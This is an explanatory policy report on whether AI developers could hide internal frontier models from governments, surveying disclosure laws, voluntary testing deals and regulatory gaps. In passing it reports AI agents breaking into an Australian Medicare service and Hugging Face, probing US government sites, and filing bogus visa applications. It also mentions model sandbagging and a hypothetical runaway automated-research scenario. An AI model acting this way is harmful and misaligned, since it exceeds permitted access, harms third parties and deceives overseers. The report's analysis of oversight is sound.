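# Could an AI company hide its most capable systems from its own government?

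## What does it mean to hide an AI capability from a government?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Most, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. Their staff work with each new model before customers, rivals or officials see it, and some models never leave the company. Governments have begun to pay attention to this period before release, because a model that can break into computer networks or speed up AI research has those abilities well before the company sells access to it. Whether a company could hide such a model from its own government, and for how long, depends on what the government can find out for itself and what the company chooses to disclose.

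### From training to release

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, describes the core of AI development as training a predictor on a very large body of data. Most other methods make use of the intelligence that this training produces. The trained model is capable but not yet a product. According to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, staff then spend weeks preparing the model for outsiders (*Under the Radar*). They train it to refuse harmful requests, build infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improve it on important tasks. Preparation takes months when safety testing and evaluation are included, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025).

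Employees can use the model in the meantime, and they often start before it is complete. Anthropic has said that its staff used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of development. This is why the best model in the world is normally an internal one.

The usual definition of internal deployment comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) instead includes any model that does privileged work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same model. This second definition covers a model that a company sells openly but also uses for research it doesn't disclose.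 The Apollo definition fits the harder case of a system that nobody outside the company can examine.

Employees may also have a stronger version than customers ever get. Researchers at AI companies work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request. Stix and colleagues point out that safeguards often reduce capability. Anthropic's Fable 5, for instance, is a version of Mythos 5 that is less capable in cyber operations, biology and AI research.

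### How far ahead are the internal models?

The internal lead is how many months a company's best internal model is ahead of the best publicly known model. The America First Policy Institute estimates it at about two months for the top companies in early 2026. Some models have stayed internal for longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and it finished Voice Engine, a speech model, in late 2022 but didn't make it public until early 2024. Stix and colleagues, who collected these dates, also cite an Anthropic employee's claim that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out.

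Some of the release delays that people cite as evidence of a lead involved no secrecy. OpenAI announced o3, its second reasoning model, in December 2024 and released it four months later. Outsiders could not use o3 in the meantime, but the public knew about it. Anthropic likewise published benchmark results for Mythos, and reported a leap in its cyber capabilities, before releasing it. A long delay before release is therefore weak evidence of an undisclosed model, meaning a trained model whose existence or abilities only people inside the company know about.

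METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published better evidence in November 2026 after spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on three recent models that Anthropic had not released. According to *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express, their training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October, so the oldest was at least three months old when METR published.

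Counting these models raised the estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic put its progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate in the documentation for a released model, and that METR arrived at 1.9 once it included the unreleased ones. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the shape of the curve matters more. He argues that the internal models rule out the view that Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same, which someone who saw only the public models could still hold.

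When capability grows faster, a lead of the same length also represents more progress. If the pace doubles, a two-month lead represents as much progress as a four-month lead did before.

### What a company can hide, and how thoroughly

A company could hide that a model exists, what it can do, or what its staff use it for. Officials might know a model's name and even have tested it without knowing that it now runs much of the company's research. Charnock and colleagues list the facts that would reveal such use: the share of internal computing that goes to internal models, how long those models work without human steering, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

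It is harder to tell whether a company is hiding a model's abilities, because the company may not know them either. Developers often discover what a model can do by using it, and test results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out its full abilities. Stix and colleagues also raise the possibility of "sandbagging", in which a model performs below its real level in a test. A company could therefore give the government a wrong result in good faith.

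Deliberate concealment comes in four degrees.

- Delay means telling late. GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI are an example, at least as far as the public was concerned.
- Omission means not telling. Safe Superintelligence, a company that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started, has never released a model and aims to offer a single product, a safe superintelligence. Stix and colleagues infer that every system it builds on the way will very likely stay inside. If it never describes them to officials, that is omission.
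- Understatement means reporting less than the company knows. An example close to the line dates from August 2026, when Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though it had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read. There the company's central estimate lay just below two, and the company thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it also called exceeding two plausible.
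- False reporting means telling the state something untrue. A company would do this if it certified to an agency that its best released model was the best it had, while its engineers worked with a stronger one.

Whether the Anthropic case counts as understatement is arguable. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty around it, and it was addressed to the public, not a regulator. A clear case of understatement would be a company giving officials a test score it knew to be far below the model's best. Silence and delay may be lawful where no rule requires a report, which makes them much less risky for a company than lying.

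### Which part of the government?

For this purpose, "the government" means several bodies. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, directs the National Security Agency, the Treasury, the cybersecurity agency CISA and other agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models have notable cyber capabilities. The White House oversees these agencies but does not automatically see what each of them has seen. Congress is a separate branch, and its committees have their own ways of requesting information.

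States act independently of the federal government. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries, so California may hold a document about internal models that no federal official has read. Foreign governments can also know more than federal officials. OpenAI and Anthropic have given Britain's AI Security Institute, as well as CAISI, access to non-public versions of the classifiers that guard their models. Telling one of these bodies does not inform the others, and the body that was told may have no power to act.

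### Why hide it, and why tell?

Competition is the most obvious reason for secrecy. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, AI Frontiers suggests, a company has little reason to sell it to rivals, who would use it to speed up their own research. Stix and colleagues argue that the income from selling access could even become small compared with the gains from using the model internally, especially if the first company to reach human-level AI takes most of the market. Even data on how a company divides its compute (the processing power that trains and runs models) might reveal a new training run long before release. Anthropic used its right to redact METR's report to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)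 reproduces, saying the details were commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster.

The risk of theft is another reason to keep a model secret. A spy service that wants to reach the frontier, not just follow it, has to steal a model before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues for more disclosure, but concedes in a footnote that keeping a model's existence secret gives some protection.

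Both are reasons to keep a model from rivals and spies. They are much weaker reasons to avoid a confidential report to an agency, which Charnock and colleagues recommend for sensitive details, though an agency can leak or be broken into. Fear of restriction is a reason to hide a model from the government itself, because the government would impose the restriction. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it could not provide Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign staff, and Anthropic withdrew both models from all users. Commerce relaxed the order before the end of the month. The America First Policy Institute estimates that more than half the researchers at top AI companies are foreign nationals, so a similar order against an internal model could stall a company's own research, and outright seizure would harm the company even more.

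Companies also have reasons to disclose their models. An agency cannot buy a model it has not heard of, and the Institute already regards cyber capabilities at the level of Mythos 5 as "must-haves" for national security. Companies also need protection. AI Frontiers argues that no private firm can match the government's expertise in defending against hostile states, and suggests that officials could share intelligence on attackers and run mock attacks. Stix and colleagues imagine an explicit trade in which companies share information about their internal systems and the government helps them with energy and security.

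Liability also gives companies a reason to disclose. A company that has put its risks and safeguards on record can point to that record after an accident, and outside reviewers may catch a fault before it leads to an accident or to enforcement action. Some companies also want help with a problem they cannot solve alone. In November 2026 OpenAI voluntarily published internal measurements of its training progress, and Pachocki wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the clearer view this gave competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the published graph as showing a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the company's next internal model, which was unreleased.

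### Is concealment already normal, or is it impossible?

Some writers hold that companies hide their best systems by default, through ordinary business practice rather than a deliberate plan. The America First Policy Institute says undisclosed models are universal in the industry and sees a loophole in federal policy. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, stress that internal use shapes everything a company later releases, so choices that no outsider can currently examine determine which products will exist.

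Stix and colleagues describe the most worrying version, in which a company uses AI systems to automate its research, so that each system helps to build a better one. The gains would come mainly from software, so the company would not need much more hardware, which is what outsiders have mostly watched. Its systems could then become much more capable with no visible warning, and a few people with access could use them for economic or political ends, including a coup in the extreme case.

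They start from an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, meaning that after a year the same performance needs a third of the training compute. They then suppose that automated research raises this to ninefold a year. At that rate, a threefold improvement takes half a year, because 9^(1/2) = 3. The calculation assumes that the faster rate holds steady, and they offer it only to give a sense of scale.

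METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. So a company can speed up without an unusual hardware surge that would reveal it. But human researchers were still in charge and used the models mainly as assistants, which is far from the runaway process Stix and colleagues describe. The public knows about the acceleration because Anthropic gave METR access.

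The opposing view is that a frontier AI system is hard to hide because so many people and resources are involved. By 2025 the cost of a frontier training run was approaching $1 billion. A run needs data centres, power, suppliers and staff, and thousands of employees may use the resulting model. When that many people know about something, some of them talk. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources. A government with subpoenas and intelligence agencies should be able to learn at least as much as a reporter.

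The two camps are partly talking about different secrets. The scale involved makes it hard for a company to hide that it has a new model. Scale does much less to expose a test score, or the fact that the model has taken over a research team's work, because only a few people may know and there is nothing to see from outside the company.

### Detection lag

Detection lag is the time between a capability existing and the state learning of it. Even successful concealment helps a company only if this lag is longer than the time the company needs to turn its lead into an advantage.

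That time varies greatly with the use. Someone with a model that finds software flaws better than any defender can might do serious damage within days. A research lead takes months to build up, and market dominance probably takes longer and leaves more traces. If a model becomes useful the day after a quarterly summary goes out, officials who rely on those summaries may not hear of it for three months, which is longer than the typical internal lead of early 2026. That could be soon enough to notice a growing research lead but far too late to prepare for a cyberattack. Officials also need time to respond, so they have to learn of the capability some time before the advantage becomes real.

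The start of the lag is uncertain because staff use models that are still in training, and people discover the models' abilities gradually through testing. A company and a regulator could in good faith disagree by weeks about when there was first something to report.

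## What must a company tell the state about models it uses only internally?

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires an American company to tell the federal government that it has trained a new model, and the government relies instead on voluntary agreements. The binding duties come from California and the European Union, and New York and Illinois will add theirs on 1 January 2027.

### The federal duty that lapsed

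For about a year, AI companies had to report some of their training runs to the US government. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. A company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the government about the training run, the security of the model's weights (the numbers learned in training that make up the model) and the results of its safety tests. No publicly known model had been trained with that many operations when Biden signed the order.

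The duty began with training, so it would have covered a model that the company never intended to release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds similarities between some tasks in the revoked order and those in Trump's order of June 2026. However, Trump's order does not require any reports.

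### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold from Biden's order, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates.

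The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control.

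A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and manages these risks. The framework must cover the review before the company uses a model extensively internally, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally bypasses the company's oversight.

The company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it notifies the office in writing of "another reasonable schedule." The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. Legislators removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements late in its passage, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million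 to $1 million.

Incident reports have a shorter deadline. A frontier developer of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Most events on the statutory list involve actual harm. Theft of model weights, for example, counts only if it leads to someone's death or injury. One event can qualify before any harm occurs: a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A purely internal model could do that, and the reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved.

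SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. For a large developer, the ban also covers statements about whether it is following its framework. Understatement on these subjects is illegal too if it misleads. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, which protects a company that reports a poor test result without knowing that its model could do better. Other false claims, such as those about how much research the model does, break this rule only if they bear on catastrophic risk or the framework.

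One important duty applies only to released models. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a frontier model, and a large developer must include the results of its risk assessments. The statute defines deployment as making the model available to a third party, but excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore use a model internally for years, and even have outside testers examine it, without publishing this report.

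Only the state Attorney General can sue for the fine of up to $1 million per violation. The fine applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but does not face it. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may forward incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but the forwarding clause does not mention the summaries of internal-use risk. The act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so a federal contract could limit the information California receives.

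### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought the act closer to California's law, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, but New York kept a much shorter deadline for reporting incidents. An office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will run the system and can write further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes two reporting channels. One is for incident reports, which must state whether internal use was involved. The other appears to follow California's channel for confidential summaries of internal-use risk.

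New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. According to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the statement should give the company's identity and contact details and, if it is privately or closely held, its ownership. New York will therefore know who is building frontier models there, though the statement does not describe what the models can do.

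Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) says large developers must regularly send summaries of internal-use risk to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The law also requires an annual audit by an independent third party, a requirement that California and New York lack, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor checking compliance could notice a missing summary, but the audits will not begin before 2028. Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the framework requirement also takes effect in this later phase.

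| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits later |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management and homeland security agency; incidents also go to the Attorney General |
| Summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets | Apparently as in California | At regular intervals |
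| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations, as Hochul announced in December 2025 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold ten times lower, 10^25 operations. It presumes that a model above this level poses "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its provider. A Code of Practice, written by independent experts for the European Commission, describes how companies can meet those duties. A company may comply in another way, but the AI Futures blog, run by the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, predicted in 2025 that regulators would examine such companies more closely. Every leading American developer except Meta had by then indicated that it would follow the Code.

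A company that follows the Code evaluates each new frontier model it places on the EU market and sends the results to the Commission's AI Office within three weeks of deployment. It also explains its security measures and reports serious incidents within days. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its revenue and, after an especially serious breach, keep its models off the European market.

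The AI Futures blog warns that if companies stop releasing their best models in Europe, the AI Office will stop receiving these reports on them. Officials might still get some notice, because companies must also forecast when their models will reach the next risk level in their own frameworks, and justify the forecast. A company that expects to reach that level within months would have to tell the AI Office, even if it had not yet decided whether to sell the model.

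The Act can also require notice earlier, even during training. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a model reaches the threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. But the Act defines a provider by what it places on the market, and recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes a company's own model when it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a model that writes the training data for a commercial chatbot. Kwon and Casper call this kind of problem "scope ambiguity". They found that some of the frontier AI rules enacted or proposed in 2025 covered only external deployment, while others covered research and development more broadly.

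### What companies tell Washington voluntarily

Federal officials see unreleased models because companies let them. CAISI's predecessor made the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The companies also supply versions with reduced safeguards, and the newer agreements allow testing in classified settings. This is better access than any of the state laws provide, since a company's summary includes only what the company found.

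The Congressional Research Service quotes the early agreements as covering major new models "prior to and following their public release", which implies that the models will be released. It adds that those agreements left out some frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a second route, for models with strong cyber capabilities. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether "model(s) under development" meet the classified threshold for a covered frontier model, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted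 partners, and the two sides can choose those partners together.

An internal model can enter this process at the first step, since the wording includes models still in development. But the 30 days of access count back from a planned release, so if the company plans no release, the order sets no date by which officials should see the model. The order also rules out using this framework to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The order's threshold concerns only cyber capabilities, so a model that was exceptionally good at AI research but ordinary at hacking would not qualify.

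The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Participation is voluntary, but companies have a reason to cooperate. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models, so a developer that doesn't take part could still face government restrictions.

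The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, executives of Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the accord, and there is no sign that it has legal force. The companies promised to work with independent auditors who check that AI systems behave as their designers intended. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes a second promise, to keep their tools from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways". A company could break this second promise even with a model it uses only internally.

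On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It met the signatories on 3 December and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company also aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance. None of these steps requires the auditor to send findings to the government. The auditor will work for the company, so what officials learn will depend on the contract and on what the company chooses to pass on.

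The arrangement may become stricter. The task force has 120 days from its creation, until about 1 February 2027, to send Trump its recommendations. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), the task force is considering mandatory incident reporting. Clayton cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. If companies had to report incidents like that, officials would learn about some internal models, but only after something had gone wrong.

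### Does a stock market listing change anything?

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in autumn 2026, so American securities law now requires it to publish far more than it did as a private company. Strauss and O'Reilly (2025) describe the main disclosure requirements in *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*. Listed companies must disclose material risks to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in annual and quarterly reports, and file shorter notices after certain events. OpenAI and Anthropic had avoided these requirements because the 2012 JOBS Act made it easier to raise very large sums without public filings.

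Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A model that doubled the pace of a company's research would seem to be material. But securities law does not require a company to publish every material fact. The company must provide the information each form requires, and no form requires a list of trained models or their test scores. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not support a private claim under the main anti-fraud rule for misleading statements, although a half-truth can.

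The listing therefore does more to stop Anthropic from making misleading statements than to make it disclose its internal models. If the company told investors that its best released model was the most capable it had, while its engineers used a much stronger one, it could face a fraud claim. If it said nothing about internal models, it would probably be safe, unless one of them created a risk serious enough to require disclosure in the annual report's risk factors. Alphabet and Meta have filed annual reports for many years without cataloguing the models their staff use. SEC filings are also public, so Anthropic's rivals can read them, which gives the company a reason to keep the wording general.

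### Would the pending bills cover internal use?

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to replace the voluntary system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, identify three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but they differ on whether a company would have to involve that regulator before using a model internally.

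The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before "internal or external deployment". CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill is still a draft. Its sponsors, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November and asked for comments. They describe it as a minimum that states could exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim and colleagues think its main weakness is that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

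Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the requirement depends on release, so a company that used a model only internally would not have to apply.

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish a framework that covers "deployment and internal-use decisions", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it. This resembles California's approach, in which the company examines itself and describes how it does so. The bill began with support from both parties, but the Republican Jay Obernolte, who led it with Trahan, has not formally joined her revised version.

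The American AI Security Act would give the NSA access to a model, and to information about its training and safety tests, before its "initial release or deployment". MeriTalk reports that the review would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30. It is unclear whether "deployment" includes use inside the company. Josh Gottheimer, the Democrat who introduced the bill with the Republican Mike Lawler, has argued for examining models before they are deployed, and MeriTalk describes his aim as assessing them before they reach users. If the bill uses "deployment" in that sense, it would not cover a model used only inside the company.

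Anthropic's own draft bill, which it has shown privately to members of Congress, mentions internal use, partly to protect it. Independent evaluators would periodically examine a company and its frontier models, and would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about any imminent risk of the most serious kinds. These reports could alert the government to an unreleased model. But only a federal judge could halt a model, at Commerce's request. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that every other agency would lose the power to suspend "development, deployment, or internal use".

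The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If it overrode California's required summaries of internal-use risk, officials would have an outside examiner who has to report only in an emergency, instead of regular reports from the company. The threshold for halting a model is high, at more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. According to Baker Botts, no incident the leading companies have disclosed so far has caused harm on that scale.

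The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is a narrower proposal that covers the facts most relevant to a secret research model. According to the office of Rep. Whitesides, it would let federal evaluators request a company's internal figures on how much AI contributes to its development work, including estimates of the work AI completes without human review. None of the other bills, as their sponsors and the press have described them, specifically covers those estimates.

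### A model never meant for release

Suppose a large developer in California trains a model with more than 10^26 operations in spring 2027 and uses it only for its own research. The developer's published framework has to cover that use. If the developer assesses the catastrophic risk, it has to send a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois will require summaries too. It must also report any critical safety incident, and it cannot lie to the public or the state about catastrophic risk. If it does any of the work in New York, it should already have filed its disclosure statement there.

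California would not require a transparency report, because the company has not deployed the model. The EU would probably receive no report on it, though it might infer from the company's risk forecasts that the model exists. At the federal level, the company could show the model to CAISI or the NSA but would not have to. Its auditor under the Accord would not have to tell them about it either. If the company is publicly listed, it could not legally mislead its investors.

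A company without products would have even fewer duties. Safe Superintelligence, for example, probably earns far less than the $500 million that makes a developer "large" in California. Even if it trained a model above the threshold, it would not have to publish a framework or send summaries of the risks from internal use. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the $1 million fine would not apply.

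## Could a company obey the rules and still keep its best system out of view?

A company can comply fully with the rules and still leave officials with little idea of what its best model can do. Many of the duties depend on decisions the company makes itself, such as whether it uses a model enough for the rules to apply, and it can make each decision in its own favour.

### Gaps in the wording

Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* looks for gaps like this in the EU's rules, the California and New York laws and one federal bill, as they stood in January 2026. It traces the gaps to product safety law, which assumes that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that the danger begins when the product reaches the market. Neither assumption holds for a model that does research for the company that built it.

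California's SB 53, for example, is unclear about which internal uses it covers. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews risk assessments when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally," but the statute does not define "extensively." The word could refer to the number of staff who use the model, the hours it runs or how much the company depends on its work. If forty researchers used a new model every day to write training code, the company could call this testing, which would be partly true because the researchers would still be finding out what the model can do.

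Kwon and Casper suggest two points at which a company's duties could begin. The first is when a model does work that the company relies on or gains access to sensitive infrastructure. This fits the risk well but depends on the company's own account. The second is when the company has used a set amount of compute to run the model. An inspector could check that figure more easily, but this test might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

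In Europe, the uncertainty comes from recital 97 of the AI Act, which excludes some purely internal models. But it also treats a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most models that a company uses for real internal work, though they note that nobody has yet tested the boundaries.

Assessments also go out of date. Customers who build on a released model want it to stay the same, but nobody puts that pressure on an internal one. Staff can retrain it on the company's own code, connect it to new tools or turn it into several variants. SB 53 leaves each large developer to explain how it decides that a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures." Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and adjusts it daily in February, with each change too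 small to count under the company's own criteria. By March the model may be far more capable, and the company has not had to disclose anything. The next quarterly summary will still fall due, but it does not have to include the company's test data.

The remaining gap is that regulators must already know what to ask for. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers hand over code, training data and model weights to the Department of Energy "on request". But officials cannot send a request to a company they don't know is covered. The bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only once the model leaves the company's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a very capable internal system for years, in breach of the bill, unless an insider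 reported it or the company released it.

This last gap is less serious for the best-known companies. Officials know OpenAI and Anthropic exist, and an official with the authority could request every model above a certain size. The gap matters more for obscure developers, and for facts nobody would think to ask about, such as a company putting an old model to a new use.

### The undisclosed-models loophole

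The America First Policy Institute finds a similar problem in federal policy and calls it the "undisclosed-models loophole". Executive Order 14409 ties government access to a planned release, and the Institute says it is unclear whether, or at what stage, officials could test a model still in development. A company could also avoid the framework by altering a model slightly, or by saying it does not intend to release that version.

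The Commerce Department's June 2026 export controls on Anthropic had the same weakness. A reportedly leaked copy of the department's letter names Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but no successors. Foreign employees who lost access to Mythos 5 could therefore have used a stronger model that the department knew little about. The America First Policy Institute calls this hypothetical model "Mythos 5.5" and cites reports that a real successor finished training in late June without facing controls.

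The Institute offers three remedies:

- Agencies could interpret the existing order as giving them access to an internal model as soon as it matches or beats the best model otherwise available inside the company, whatever its stage of development. The framework would still be voluntary, so a company determined to say little could decline.
- The president could require top companies to submit such models to the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies. This would include models that would probably pass the classified cyber threshold if someone tested them, which matters because a company may not know exactly where a classified threshold lies.
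- Companies could report regularly, perhaps every month, on their best undisclosed models. The reports could include benchmark scores, the compute devoted to internal use and any security weaknesses. Officials would learn about the models but would not get to use them.

These proposals, like the order, set a threshold based on cyber capabilities. The Institute wants similar tests for other dangers, such as biological weapons, once models become capable enough in those areas, but it does not propose a test for AI research.

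The hardest case is a company that has never released anything. The America First Policy Institute says the US government has no visibility into Safe Superintelligence because it has no public product. Officials have nothing to test, so they have no starting point for guessing what the company has built. Compulsory access would help only if officials counted the company among the "top" developers, and they would have to decide that from other evidence, such as its funding, staff or chips.

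### How late have companies told governments about incidents?

Two incidents in 2026, both involving OpenAI, give some real dates.

- Australian Medicare portal: a model gained access on 18 June, OpenAI knew by 12 August, and it told the government on 10 September.
- US government websites: agents probed the sites during the summer, and OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September.

Disclosure rules tend to miss models like the one in the Australian case. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes it as an experimental, internal-only model that OpenAI did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its products. OpenAI had given it a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. To answer it, the model got into the non-public part of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme,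 and ran commands there. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the government's own systems did not detect the breach and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why.

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a more exact timeline, based on emails and text messages released by the Australian government. The breach happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company had begun that review after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's email reached Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to discover the breach and at least 29 to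 report it.

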